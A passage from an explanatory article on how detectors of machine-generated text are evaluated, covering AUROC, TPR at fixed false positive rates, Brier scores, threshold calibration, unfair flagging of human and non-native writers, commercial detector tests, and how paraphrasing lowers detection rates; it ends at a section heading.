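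Tufts and colleagues also measured the correlation between AUROC and the TPR at each FPR, across all their tasks, detectors and generators. The correlation was strongest at FPRs of 40% to 60%. It was about 0.75 at low FPRs, so AUROC still gives some information about a detector's performance at those rates. But some of the detectors were close to guessing, and they probably strengthen the correlation by doing badly on both measures. AUROC is likely to be less helpful for choosing among good detectors, as the table above suggests.

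A detector with an almost perfect AUROC can still miss most machine text at a low FPR. Hans and colleagues tried Binoculars with several pairs of language models. Two pairs, both using Llama models, had an AUROC of 0.9968. At an FPR of 0.01%, the first caught 0.3% of the machine text and the second caught 20.9%, yet F1 was higher for the first, at 0.984 compared with 0.976. The two results may come from different test sets, so they don't establish which pair is better, but neither AUROC nor F1 reflects the difference in detection rates at this FPR.

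TPR at a fixed FPR still depends on which FPR is chosen. On student essays, Hans and colleagues found that perplexity caught 90% of machine text at a 1% FPR when computed with a LLaMA model and 88% when computed with Falcon. At a 0.01% FPR, it caught 42% with LLaMA and 78% with Falcon. TPR can change just as steeply between higher FPRs. Tufts and colleagues found that LogRank caught 9% of all machine text at a 1% FPR and 40% at 5%.

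### Partial areas and precision–recall curves

Partial AUROC measures only the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate (FPR). In the ten-passage example, the area up to an FPR of 20% is 0.12 out of a possible 0.20, or 60%. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a limit of 1% because the full AUROC had become "saturated", meaning that the values were too close together to distinguish the detectors. Partial areas are comparable only if they use the same limit and scaling.

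Li and colleagues' platform reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) as well as TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under it summarizes how trustworthy the flags remain as the detector tries to catch more machine text, which is close to what a teacher wants to know. For the ten passages it is about 0.90. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of machine text in the test set. A detector that guesses at random gets about 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.1 on one with 10% machine text, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without the class sizes.

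### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each passage's score and its target, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. Lower values are better. Unlike the measures so far, it partly reflects whether a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability.

Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, a report on detector tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculate the score separately for human and machine passages. For the ten passages:

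- Human part: (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.60²) / 5 = 0.1005
- Machine part: (0.75² + 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10²) / 5 = 0.181

The machine part is larger, so this detector's scores are further from the target on machine text. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the human passage that scored 0.60 accounts for 72% of the human part.

The overall score is a weighted average:

Brier score = λ × machine part + (1 − λ) × human part

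Here λ is the share of machine text among the passages the detector will score. That share is rarely known, so researchers usually set λ to one half, which gives 0.141 in the example.

The two parts reveal a failure that doesn't affect AUROC. Suppose five human passages score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and five machine passages score 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the machine passages. The human part is an excellent 0.001, while the machine part is 0.85. The overall score of 0.42 is worse than the 0.25 for a detector that gives every passage 0.5. The opposite case, in which every score is close to 1, does more harm because a threshold of 0.5 flags every human writer, even though the AUROC can still be perfect. Iyer and colleagues warn that reading such scores as probabilities would be highly misleading,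 and they treat a human part above 0.25 as a sign of poor calibration.

Moving the threshold to 0.055 would fix the first case, but moving the threshold can't fix a bad ranking. It makes sense to report both the Brier score and AUROC, as NIST did in the pilot study and does in its 2026 text challenge.

A useless detector can also get a good overall Brier score. If only 10% of passages are machine text, the ten-passage detector scores 0.109. A program that gives every passage a score of 0 gets a better result, 0.100, even though it never detects machine text. Its machine part is 1, the worst possible, so publishing both parts reveals the failure.

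*Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* adds expected calibration error, which tests the probabilities more directly. It reduces the grouping check described earlier to one number, the average gap between each group's mean score and its share of machine text, weighted by group size. With the ten passages split at 0.5, the lower group averages 0.18 and contains 20% machine text, while the upper group averages 0.71 and contains 80%. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.09, so the error is 0.055. However, on a balanced test set, a detector that gives every passage 0.5 has a calibration error of zero even though its scores don't distinguish machine text from human text.

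### How rankings change with the measure

Stowe and Patil examined how much these differences matter when researchers compare real detectors. They ran 15 variants of six publicly available systems:

- Binoculars and RADAR, with one variant each.
- Fast-DetectGPT with three different scoring models.
- Two variants of Zippy, which measures how well a passage compresses together with known machine text.
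- Four variants of BiScope, a classifier built on a language model's prediction errors, each trained on a different kind of writing.
- Four variants of DeTeCtive, each trained on a different collection.

The seven English test sets came from four benchmarks. Three were from MAGE (a general sample, texts from unseen domains, and paraphrases of those texts), two from an extension of HC3, and one each from RAID and M4GT-Bench. All 15 variants had an AUROC of 0.60 or less on at least one test set, and all but one reached 0.82 or more on their best test set.

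Stowe and Patil ranked the variants from 1 (best) to 15 on each test set and averaged the ranks. They calculated precision, recall, F1, accuracy and average recall at two thresholds. The first was the default of 0.5, or the detector's classification where its software gave one. The second was meant to equalize the two error rates. They set it for each variant using 1,000 passages from each collection, which they left out of the test. They also ranked the variants by AUROC and by TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.01%.

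| Mean rank | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon-7B) | DeTeCtive (*MAGE*) | BiScope (essays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, default threshold | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Precision, EER threshold | 11.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Recall, default threshold | 11.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Recall, EER threshold | 1.0 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| F1, default threshold | 7.9 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| AUROC | 4.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
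| TPR at 1% FPR | 5.3 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 6.7 |

DeTeCtive trained on *MAGE* had the best average rank for F1 at the default threshold, but its average rank for AUROC was only 10.0. This is probably because it compares a passage with a limited number of neighbors, which would produce many tied scores and lower its AUROC. BiScope trained on essays rarely flags anything, so its precision is high and its recall is very low. Its mean rank varied more across the measures than any other variant's, with a variance of 15.25, or a standard deviation of about four places. BiScope trained on scientific papers varied least, with a variance of 0.77, but it was mediocre on every measure.

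Changing the threshold turned Binoculars from a cautious detector into the one with the highest recall on all seven test sets. When a threshold makes the two error rates equal, recall and average recall are also equal, so a detector should rank the same on both. Binoculars ranked first on recall but 11.7 on average recall, so the threshold can't have equalized the error rates on the individual test sets. A single threshold per detector may fit such different test sets badly, or something may have gone wrong with Binoculars' scores, which run in the opposite direction from most detectors' scores. Either way, part of the change in rankings comes from a badly placed threshold rather than from the choice of measure.

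Ranks also don't show how much detectors differ. The Falcon-7B version of Fast-DetectGPT had a mean AUROC of 0.80 over the seven sets, and DeTeCtive trained on *MAGE* had 0.79. Their mean ranks were nearly eight places apart, so a developer could truthfully describe them as almost equal by AUROC or far apart by rank.

### Which measure should researchers report?

Hans and colleagues argue for reporting TPR at a fixed, very low FPR because the worst harms come from falsely accusing human writers. They criticize earlier papers, including the DetectGPT paper, for reporting only AUROC and F1. Tufts and colleagues want TPR at a fixed FPR to become the standard measure, though they also call AUROC important for a complete evaluation.

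The main practical objection is that the measure depends on very few passages. Hans and colleagues use an FPR of 0.01%, or one wrong flag in 10,000 human passages, but their news collection has only 2,500. In effect, they report the TPR with no false positives, and even with no wrong flags among 2,500 passages, the true FPR could be about 0.1%. Stowe and Patil's rankings at 0.01% have the same weakness, since their largest test sets contain about 5,000 human passages. They also found that the TPR at a 1% FPR became erratic when most of the sample was machine text, which leaves few human passages to set the threshold.

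Hans and colleagues estimated this instability for Binoculars by repeatedly drawing a third of the passages. Depending on the collection, the standard error of the TPR was about 9 to 140 times that of AUROC. The TPR's standard error was still under half a percentage point, which is tolerable for a detector that separates the classes almost perfectly. It would probably be larger for a weaker detector, because more machine-generated passages would score close to the threshold.

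Bao and colleagues prefer AUROC because it describes a detector at every threshold instead of one chosen by the researcher. Stowe and Patil also find it valuable in most situations because it gives users better control over the trade-off between false positives and missed machine text. These reasons support publishing the ROC curve more than the area under it. The curve shows users how much machine text a detector would miss at a 1% or 5% FPR, but an AUROC of 0.92 could mean that it catches 69% of machine text at a low FPR or none at all, as happened with GPT-4o's peer reviews.

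In practice the two camps overlap. Bao and colleagues also report that Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of stories written by ChatGPT at a 1% FPR and 98% at a 10% FPR. Stowe and Patil recommend TPR at a low FPR for student essays, where a false accusation is serious, but accept F1 for spam filtering, where machine text is common and a false positive does less harm. For any use that can lead to an accusation, the evidence supports reporting TPR at a low FPR, along with the number of human passages used to measure the FPR.

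Neither AUROC nor TPR at a fixed FPR measures the error that comes from using a threshold chosen in advance. To calculate the TPR at a 1% FPR, researchers usually set the threshold using the labels of the test passages. A teacher has no such labels and must use an existing threshold, and Longformer failed on *MAGE*'s unseen domains when used this way. For measures such as accuracy and F1, Li and colleagues come closer to the teacher's situation by fixing the threshold before testing and keeping it for both the original passages and altered versions.

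## Choosing a threshold and wrongly flagging human writers

Someone can set a threshold in advance using only human-written passages. They score passages known to be human-written, sort the scores, and choose the FPR they will accept. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile. With 1,000 human essays, that is the tenth-highest score, because ten essays then score at or above it. The method needs no machine text, so it works for any generator, but it doesn't show how much machine text the detector will catch.

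Even on writing of the same kind, the threshold gives only approximately the intended FPR. Ten essays decide where it falls, and another thousand essays from the same students would put it somewhere else. The true FPR will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, reduces this uncertainty by scoring 80,000 human documents, 10,000 in each of eight formats. It sets a threshold only where at least 25 or so false positives are expected, so the lowest FPR it can target is 0.03% for the whole collection and 0.25% for a single format.

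### When the target fails on other writing

A percentile applies only to the kind of writing it came from. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors on 2,000 human texts from one benchmark, aiming for an FPR of at most 5%, and then applied them to the DetectRL-X benchmark, where the FPRs ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%. Chance can't explain the upper end, since 2,000 texts are enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about one percentage point. The paper's own detector also exceeded the target, with an FPR of 6.95%.

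An overall FPR can also hide large differences within a collection. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) applied one threshold to short passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and the FPR varied greatly between them. The paper concludes that any group of writers, such as people writing in a second language, needs its own calibration and test.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of text, and a small adjustment of this sort greatly improved *MAGE*'s Longformer on unseen domains. But each threshold requires its own set of human passages. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested a method that sets one threshold for each range of passage lengths. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 human passages in a range before it can flag anything there. When the ranges were 100 tokens wide, most had fewer than 999, so the detector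 never flagged passages of those lengths.

### What share of the flags are right

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and scores 10,000 passages.

| Machine share | Machine passages flagged | Human passages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 96% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |

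In the last row, more than half of the flagged passages are human writing, although the detector is exactly as good as in the first row. The general formula, with π for the share of machine text, is:

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When machine text is rare, lowering the FPR increases the share of flags that are correct much more than raising the TPR does. If 1% of passages are machine-written and the FPR is 1%, raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 48% to 50%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would increase it to 82%, even if the TPR fell to 45%.

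When machine text is common, a 1% FPR makes a smaller share of flags wrong. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 position papers with Pangram. It rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, which implies about 970 submissions. An FPR of 1% would produce at most about ten wrong flags. If the conference relied on the flags alone, roughly 94% or more of the rejections would be right, but up to about ten papers would be wrongly rejected.

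Repeated checks raise the risk for each writer. If a student submits 40 essays during a degree and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged is 33%. But one person's essays resemble each other, so the risk is probably lower for most students and much higher for a few whose style looks machine-written.

Flagging a text when any one of several detectors does also raises the FPR. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 language models, and set each threshold at an FPR of 1%. When they flagged an abstract if any detector did, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The figure would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent. Calibrating the 23 detectors as one system brought the FPR back to about 1%, and the system still caught a median of 99.3% of each model's text. A school that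 runs essays through three detectors and acts on any flag should calibrate the three together.

### How many human passages a low rate requires

The 762 human passages in *MAGE*'s hardest set are too few to measure a low FPR precisely. If a detector flags 1% of them, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

1% ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 762) = 1% ± 0.7%

The true rate could therefore be between roughly 0.3% and 1.7%. This approximation is slightly optimistic for such small counts, and an exact calculation for eight flags out of 762 gives about 0.5% to 2.1%.

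Showing that a detector has a low FPR takes many human-written passages, even if it flags none of them. If the true FPR were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no wrong flags in 600 passages would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test therefore needs about 600 passages without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%. If there is one error, it needs more than 900.

| To show that the FPR is below | Passages needed with no wrong flag | Passages needed with one wrong flag |
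|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These numbers assume that the passages are independent. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, which would put the FPR below about 0.6%. But the passages came from 99 authors, five each. If a detector tends to give the same result for all of one author's passages, the evidence is closer to 99 independent passages than 495, and the upper limit is closer to 3%.

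### Checking every section of a website

Cui and colleagues' evaluation of NormDetect, a detector for websites, includes a check on separate kinds of writing. NormDetect cleans up invisible characters and look-alike letters, computes a Binoculars score, and combines this with a small classifier for the section of the site where the text appeared. The evaluation uses eight domains of the RAID benchmark as the sections, including news, poetry, recipes and Reddit posts.

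They used 3,000 human passages to set one threshold for the whole site at a target FPR of 0.1%, then tested it on 7,521 other human passages. A detector passed if the upper 95% confidence limit on its FPR was at most 1% in every section. The table shows how many human passages four of the detectors wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Poetry (1,000) | Reddit (1,000) | Reviews (521) | All (7,521) | Highest limit in any section | Machine text caught |
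|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormDetect | 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.91% | 55.5% |
| Binoculars, cleaned text | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.91% | 50.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 8 | 5 | 0 | 21 | 1.44% | 60.3% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1.20% | 82.8% |

NormDetect's false positive rate across the whole site was 0.11%, close to its target of 0.1%. It flagged 0.4% of human posts on Reddit, four times the target, but had no false positives in five of the eight sections. Nearly all of the human writing it wrongly flagged was poems and forum posts.

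NormDetect caught the most machine text of any detector that passed, but this ranking depends heavily on a couple of reviews. The DeBERTa classifier caught far more and had one fewer false positive overall than NormDetect. It failed because two of its false positives were among the reviews, where Cui and colleagues had only 521 passages. With one false positive there instead of two, its limit would have been 0.91% and it would have passed. The test also checks only for an FPR of 1%. Confirming the 0.1% target would take about 3,000 passages in each section with no false positives.

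All the passages came from RAID, and Cui and colleagues set the threshold using passages from every section. A website that opened a new section could not be sure that the threshold would work there.

### Open detectors on three human-only collections

Stowe and Patil tested what happens on human writing that played no part in building a detector. They ran the 15 public variants described earlier, and 12 classifiers that they had trained themselves, on three collections that contain only human text:

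- 1,630 pieces of creative fiction.
- 5,000 persuasive essays by students aged 11 to 17.
- The combined posts of 5,000 users of X (formerly Twitter), which average just 26 words per user.

They compared the results with the share of machine text that each detector caught on their seven benchmark test sets.

| Detector | Stories flagged | Student essays flagged | X posts flagged | Machine text caught |
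|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiScope (creative writing) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Binoculars | 10% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon-7B) | 25% | 17% | 4% | 63% |
| RoBERTa trained on extended HC3 | 47% | 31% | 0% | 83% |
| DeTeCtive (M4GT-Bench) | 55% | 7% | 37% | 85% |
| RoBERTa trained on *MAGE* | 63% | 46% | 97% | 91% |

None of the 27 detectors scored above 0.8 on both average accuracy across the human collections and recall of machine text. Those that rarely flagged human writers missed about half of the machine text or more, and those that caught most of the machine text flagged human writers too often for any school to accept. A low average false positive rate could also hide a high rate for one group. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, flagged relatively few human-written X posts but a quarter of the human-written stories.

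Stowe and Patil used each detector's default threshold. Some of these detectors may rank human and machine text well and need only a different threshold, as *MAGE*'s Longformer did. The results are therefore a reason for caution about using a downloaded detector without adjusting it, but they don't establish the best that each one could do. They also don't cover commercial detectors.

### Writers whose first language is not English

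The best-known evidence of unfair flagging is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, April 2023). The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

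Liang and colleagues attributed this to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the text. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

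The comparison between the two sets of essays is weaker evidence than the experiment. The sets also differ in the writers' ages, the topics and the source, so the gap between 61% and 5% can't be attributed to first language alone. Liang and colleagues point out that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) retested for this bias with a current product, using nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Three of the six admissions cycles predate ChatGPT, which provided a large set of real essays almost certainly written by humans. They found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring, but applicants to a competitive master's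 program probably write better English than many of the people who take TOEFL. The detectors also wrongly flagged so few applicants that the study could have missed a modest difference.

The perplexity explanation may not hold in other languages either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that essays by non-native speakers had higher entropy on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. A detector that flags predictable text would then tend to flag non-native writers less often than native ones.

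*Style as a Confound* (2026) raises the more basic objection that non-native academic writers may get higher detection scores because of their subject, the conventions of their discipline or their personal habits rather than their English. To separate these causes, the study compares original texts with edited versions, which keeps the author and the content constant. Until more studies do this for current detectors, the 61% figure is best read as a finding about a group of early detectors. It is poor evidence of how often a 2026 product flags non-native writers, but the mechanism behind it is still a good reason to test any product on them.

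### Jabarian and Imas's test of commercial detectors

The most favorable evidence for commercial detectors comes from two economists at the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020:

- 1,000 excerpts from novels.
- 300 news articles.
- 200 Amazon reviews.
- 200 blog posts.
- 192 résumés.
- 100 restaurant reviews.

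GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every human passage, on the same topic and of about the same length. The human passages' average length ranged from 80 words for Amazon reviews to 967 for novels. The economists then scored all the passages with three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and with the RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output.

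The study compares the detectors under a policy cap, its term for the highest FPR that a user will tolerate. This is like measuring TPR at a fixed FPR, except that the study reports the share of machine text missed instead of the share caught. The table gives the results at a plain threshold of 0.5 and at caps of 0.5% and 1%. The ranges cover the four generators.

| Detector | Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | Machine text missed, threshold 0.5 | Missed at 0.5% cap | Missed at 1% cap |
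|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% cap while catching nearly all the machine text from every generator. It was also the cheapest, at about 2.3 cents per machine passage caught, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. After the economists put the machine text through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, Pangram missed at most 5% of any group of passages, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

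Very short passages were harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas tested about 160 human passages of under 50 words, with counterparts from each generator. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews, but none of the blog posts or news. GPTZero's rates were 3.0% and 3.3% for the reviews and 1.7% for the blog posts. On short reviews, both detectors exceeded the 0.5% cap, though each of these rates reflects only one or two wrongly flagged passages. Jabarian and Imas left out Originality.ai because it rejected some of the short passages.

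GPTZero had a 100% miss rate because 14 human passages, or 0.7%, scored as high as the machine text, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them flagged nothing. GPTZero replied that the economists should have used its verdict on the whole document instead of an average of the scores for individual sentences. In the company's own rerun, GPTZero and Pangram each flagged one human passage, and GPTZero caught 99.3% of the machine text while Pangram caught 98.9%. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and it tested a version of its detector from December 2025, after the original study appeared. But its objection to the sentence average is sound, and the 100% figure shouldn't count against the product.

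Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds for the policy caps on the same passages they then used to measure the errors, an advantage that users don't have. They also report error rates at thresholds fitted separately to each genre. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. The result at a threshold of 0.5 is more convincing, because nobody fitted that threshold to the data. There were no wrong flags among 1,992 passages, which puts the true FPR below about 0.15% for writing of this kind. The collection was too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, because even one wrong flag would give an FPR of 0.05%.

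Half of the human passages were long excerpts from novels, and none were student essays. All the machine text came from one plain prompt. The near-zero miss rates therefore apply to people who ask for a text and submit it unedited.

### Do independent tests from 2026 agree?

The detectors mostly had low false positive rates in these tests. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). Epoch AI also found clean results for Pangram and GPTZero. Originality.ai did worse in Epoch AI's test, mainly on fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages.

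The study by Isley and colleagues comes closest to how a university would use these tools. Each applicant submitted at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, Pangram flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8% when the researchers counted only its high-confidence verdicts. The rates per essay were lower.

These low rates depend on which results the user counts as AI use. Both products can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly machine. When Isley and colleagues counted that label and GPTZero's less confident verdicts as AI use, GPTZero's FPR per essay rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose sharply when they counted "mixed". A university that treats "mixed" as evidence of misconduct therefore can't rely on an FPR that counts only "AI" verdicts.

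How the text is prepared can also change a detector's verdict. Some of the essays extracted from application files still contained headings, essay questions or formatting marks. Removing these changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI, although the applicants' own words stayed the same.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9% to 15% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, far above the rates of under 1% that vendors advertise. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because the abstracts date from after ChatGPT's release and some of their authors probably used it. The paper notes that the flags are not confirmed false positives. Studies that used only older writing are better evidence about the FPR, although they can't show whether people now write differently enough to change it.

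The tests agree less on how much machine text Pangram misses. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 10% of the passages in which models imitated an author. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, where models reworked human abstracts, Pangram called between 6.5% and 80% of the results fully human, depending on the model. In exchange for its very low FPR, Pangram evidently misses a lot of text that a model has reworked.

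None of these tests covers Pangram 4. Isley and colleagues used version 3.1, and the other two studies used 3.3.2, which the company has since retired.

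## Machine text that has been paraphrased

A second model can paraphrase a machine-generated passage before anyone checks it, keeping most of the meaning but changing many of the words. Benchmark builders usually still label the result machine text, since a model chose both the old wording and the new. In 2023, paraphrasing sharply reduced how much machine text detectors caught. Later results are more mixed, partly because researchers differ in how they treat the human passages in these tests.

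### What rewording does to a score

Most zero-shot detectors look for tokens that a language model finds likely, and rewording replaces some of those tokens. In the earlier perplexity example, a passage with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125 had a perplexity of about 3.4, so a detector with a threshold of 5 labeled it machine text. If a synonym with a probability of 0.03125 replaces the second token and the other probabilities stay the same, the product of the probabilities falls from 1/128 to 1/1,024. The perplexity rises to about 5.7, and the detector labels the passage human. In real text the later probabilities change too, because each depends on the words before it.

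Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in human and machine passages with synonyms. Binoculars then scored both classes as more human, but its scores for machine text moved more than twice as far because machine text contains more high-probability words for synonyms to replace. The substitutions hardly affected two trained classifiers in the same study.

Rewriting whole sentences can also make machine text easier to detect. The paraphraser is itself a language model and tends to choose words to which language models assign high probability, so the paraphrase may be more predictable than the original if the original generator sampled its words freely. If the generator always picked the most likely token, almost any rewording makes the text less predictable, and the same paraphraser can make the passage harder to detect.

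Trained detectors don't depend directly on token probabilities, but a paraphrase can still differ from the machine text they learned from. *ARB* (2026) reports that trained detectors lose about 12 to 13 points of average recall on HC3 Plus, which includes translated, summarized and paraphrased ChatGPT answers.

### DIPPER and the 2023 finding

The best-known early test is in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces DIPPER, a paraphraser that can reword several sentences together and take the surrounding text into account. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on 6.3 million pairs of passages. Each pair came from two English translations of the same foreign novel, so the passages shared a meaning but differed in wording. Separate settings control how many words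 DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the content.

Krishna and colleagues had language models continue Wikipedia articles for 300 tokens and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human continuations. The table shows how much of GPT-2 XL's text each of three detectors caught.

| Text | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 21.6% | 13.9% |
| Word setting 20 | 28.7% | 19.2% | 9.1% |
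| Word setting 40 | 15.4% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Word setting 60 | 8.7% | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Word setting 60, reordering 60 | 4.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% |

The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning. Even at the strongest setting, 94.3% of the paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's text were closer in meaning to the original than two human translations of the same passage typically are to each other, according to an automatic similarity measure.

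DetectGPT's sharp drop is consistent with its method, since it looks for text at a probability peak and a different model's rewording is unlikely to land on one. The other two detectors' rates could not fall far, because they caught less than a quarter of the original text. DetectGPT also caught none of the continuations by a GPT-3.5 model at a 1% FPR, even before paraphrasing. At the strongest paraphrasing setting, the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier fell from 30.0% to 15.6% on that model's continuations, but only from 40.5% to 38.1% on its answers to questions.

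One program, RankGen, detected more of GPT-2 XL's text after paraphrasing, with its detection rate rising from 13.5% to 28.5%. RankGen scores how well a continuation fits its prompt, and Krishna and colleagues attribute the rise to the paraphrases being worse continuations. The result was an early sign that paraphrasing can leave traces of its own.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defense against paraphrasing in which the company that provides a language model stores everything the model generates. When someone submits a suspicious passage, the company searches its records for the closest match instead of looking for statistical signs of machine authorship. It flags the passage if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase keeps most of the original's content, so the search can often find the original.

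In a small test with 3,000 stored GPT-3.5 answers, BM25, a standard keyword-search method, detected 96.2% of the most heavily paraphrased answers. A larger test used two collections of 15 million stored outputs each. At a 1% false positive rate, the search detected 97.3% of paraphrases in the book-based collection and 80.4% in the Wikipedia-based one.

Those collections are small compared with a commercial provider's records. At five million queries a day, which Krishna and colleagues considered a conservative figure, a provider would accumulate 15 million outputs in three days. As the Wikipedia collection grew from one million outputs to 15 million, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. If it kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase, a year of outputs would lower it to a little over 60%. This is only a rough extrapolation, and a better search method might do well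 at that scale.

Retrieval has other limits:

- It caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the submitted text was only 20 tokens long. Performance leveled off at around 50 tokens.
- A provider can find only its own model's outputs, and people who run an open model on their own computers leave no central record.
- A model may have reproduced a famous human text from memory, and the search would then flag the human original.
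- Answering queries about the database could reveal something about other users' private conversations.

A teacher can't run such a search without the provider's help, so retrieval doesn't solve the problem for detectors that work from the text alone.

### MAGE's eighth setting

*MAGE* based its last and hardest test on setting 7, which has four unseen domains and machine text from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the passages one sentence at a time. The table shows Longformer's results with its original threshold and with the adjusted one described earlier.

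| Setting and threshold | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, original | 47.50% | 99.14% | 0.94 |
| 8, original | 47.84% | 81.73% | 0.75 |
| 7, adjusted | 11.22% | 84.12% | 0.94 |
| 8, adjusted | 11.22% | 37.05% | 0.75 |

With the adjusted threshold, Longformer missed nearly two-thirds of the text labeled as machine-generated. With the original threshold, it caught far more but also flagged almost half of the human passages. The weaker detectors also did worse, with FastText's AUROC falling from 0.74 to 0.66 and GLTR's from 0.73 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing.

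*MAGE* paraphrased the human passages as well as the GPT-4 text and labeled all the paraphrases machine text, keeping the original human passages as the human class. The drop in Longformer's performance therefore doesn't show how well it detects paraphrased GPT-4 text alone, because it also depends on how often the detector flags human text that a model has reworded.

*MAGE* doesn't report separate results for paraphrased GPT-4 passages and paraphrased human ones, so Longformer's MachineRec of 37.05% could reflect very different results. If the two groups are the same size and make up the whole machine class, Longformer could have caught 74% of the GPT-4 passages and none of the human ones, or 37% of each. The first would be a modest fall from 84%, and the second a much larger one. Whether paraphrased human text should count as machine text at all is also an open question.

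*MAGE* attributes the fall in AUROC to a shift in perplexity. After paraphrasing, human passages typically had higher perplexity than some groups of passages labeled machine and lower perplexity than others, so no single perplexity threshold can separate the two classes.

### Results on RAID and DetectRL

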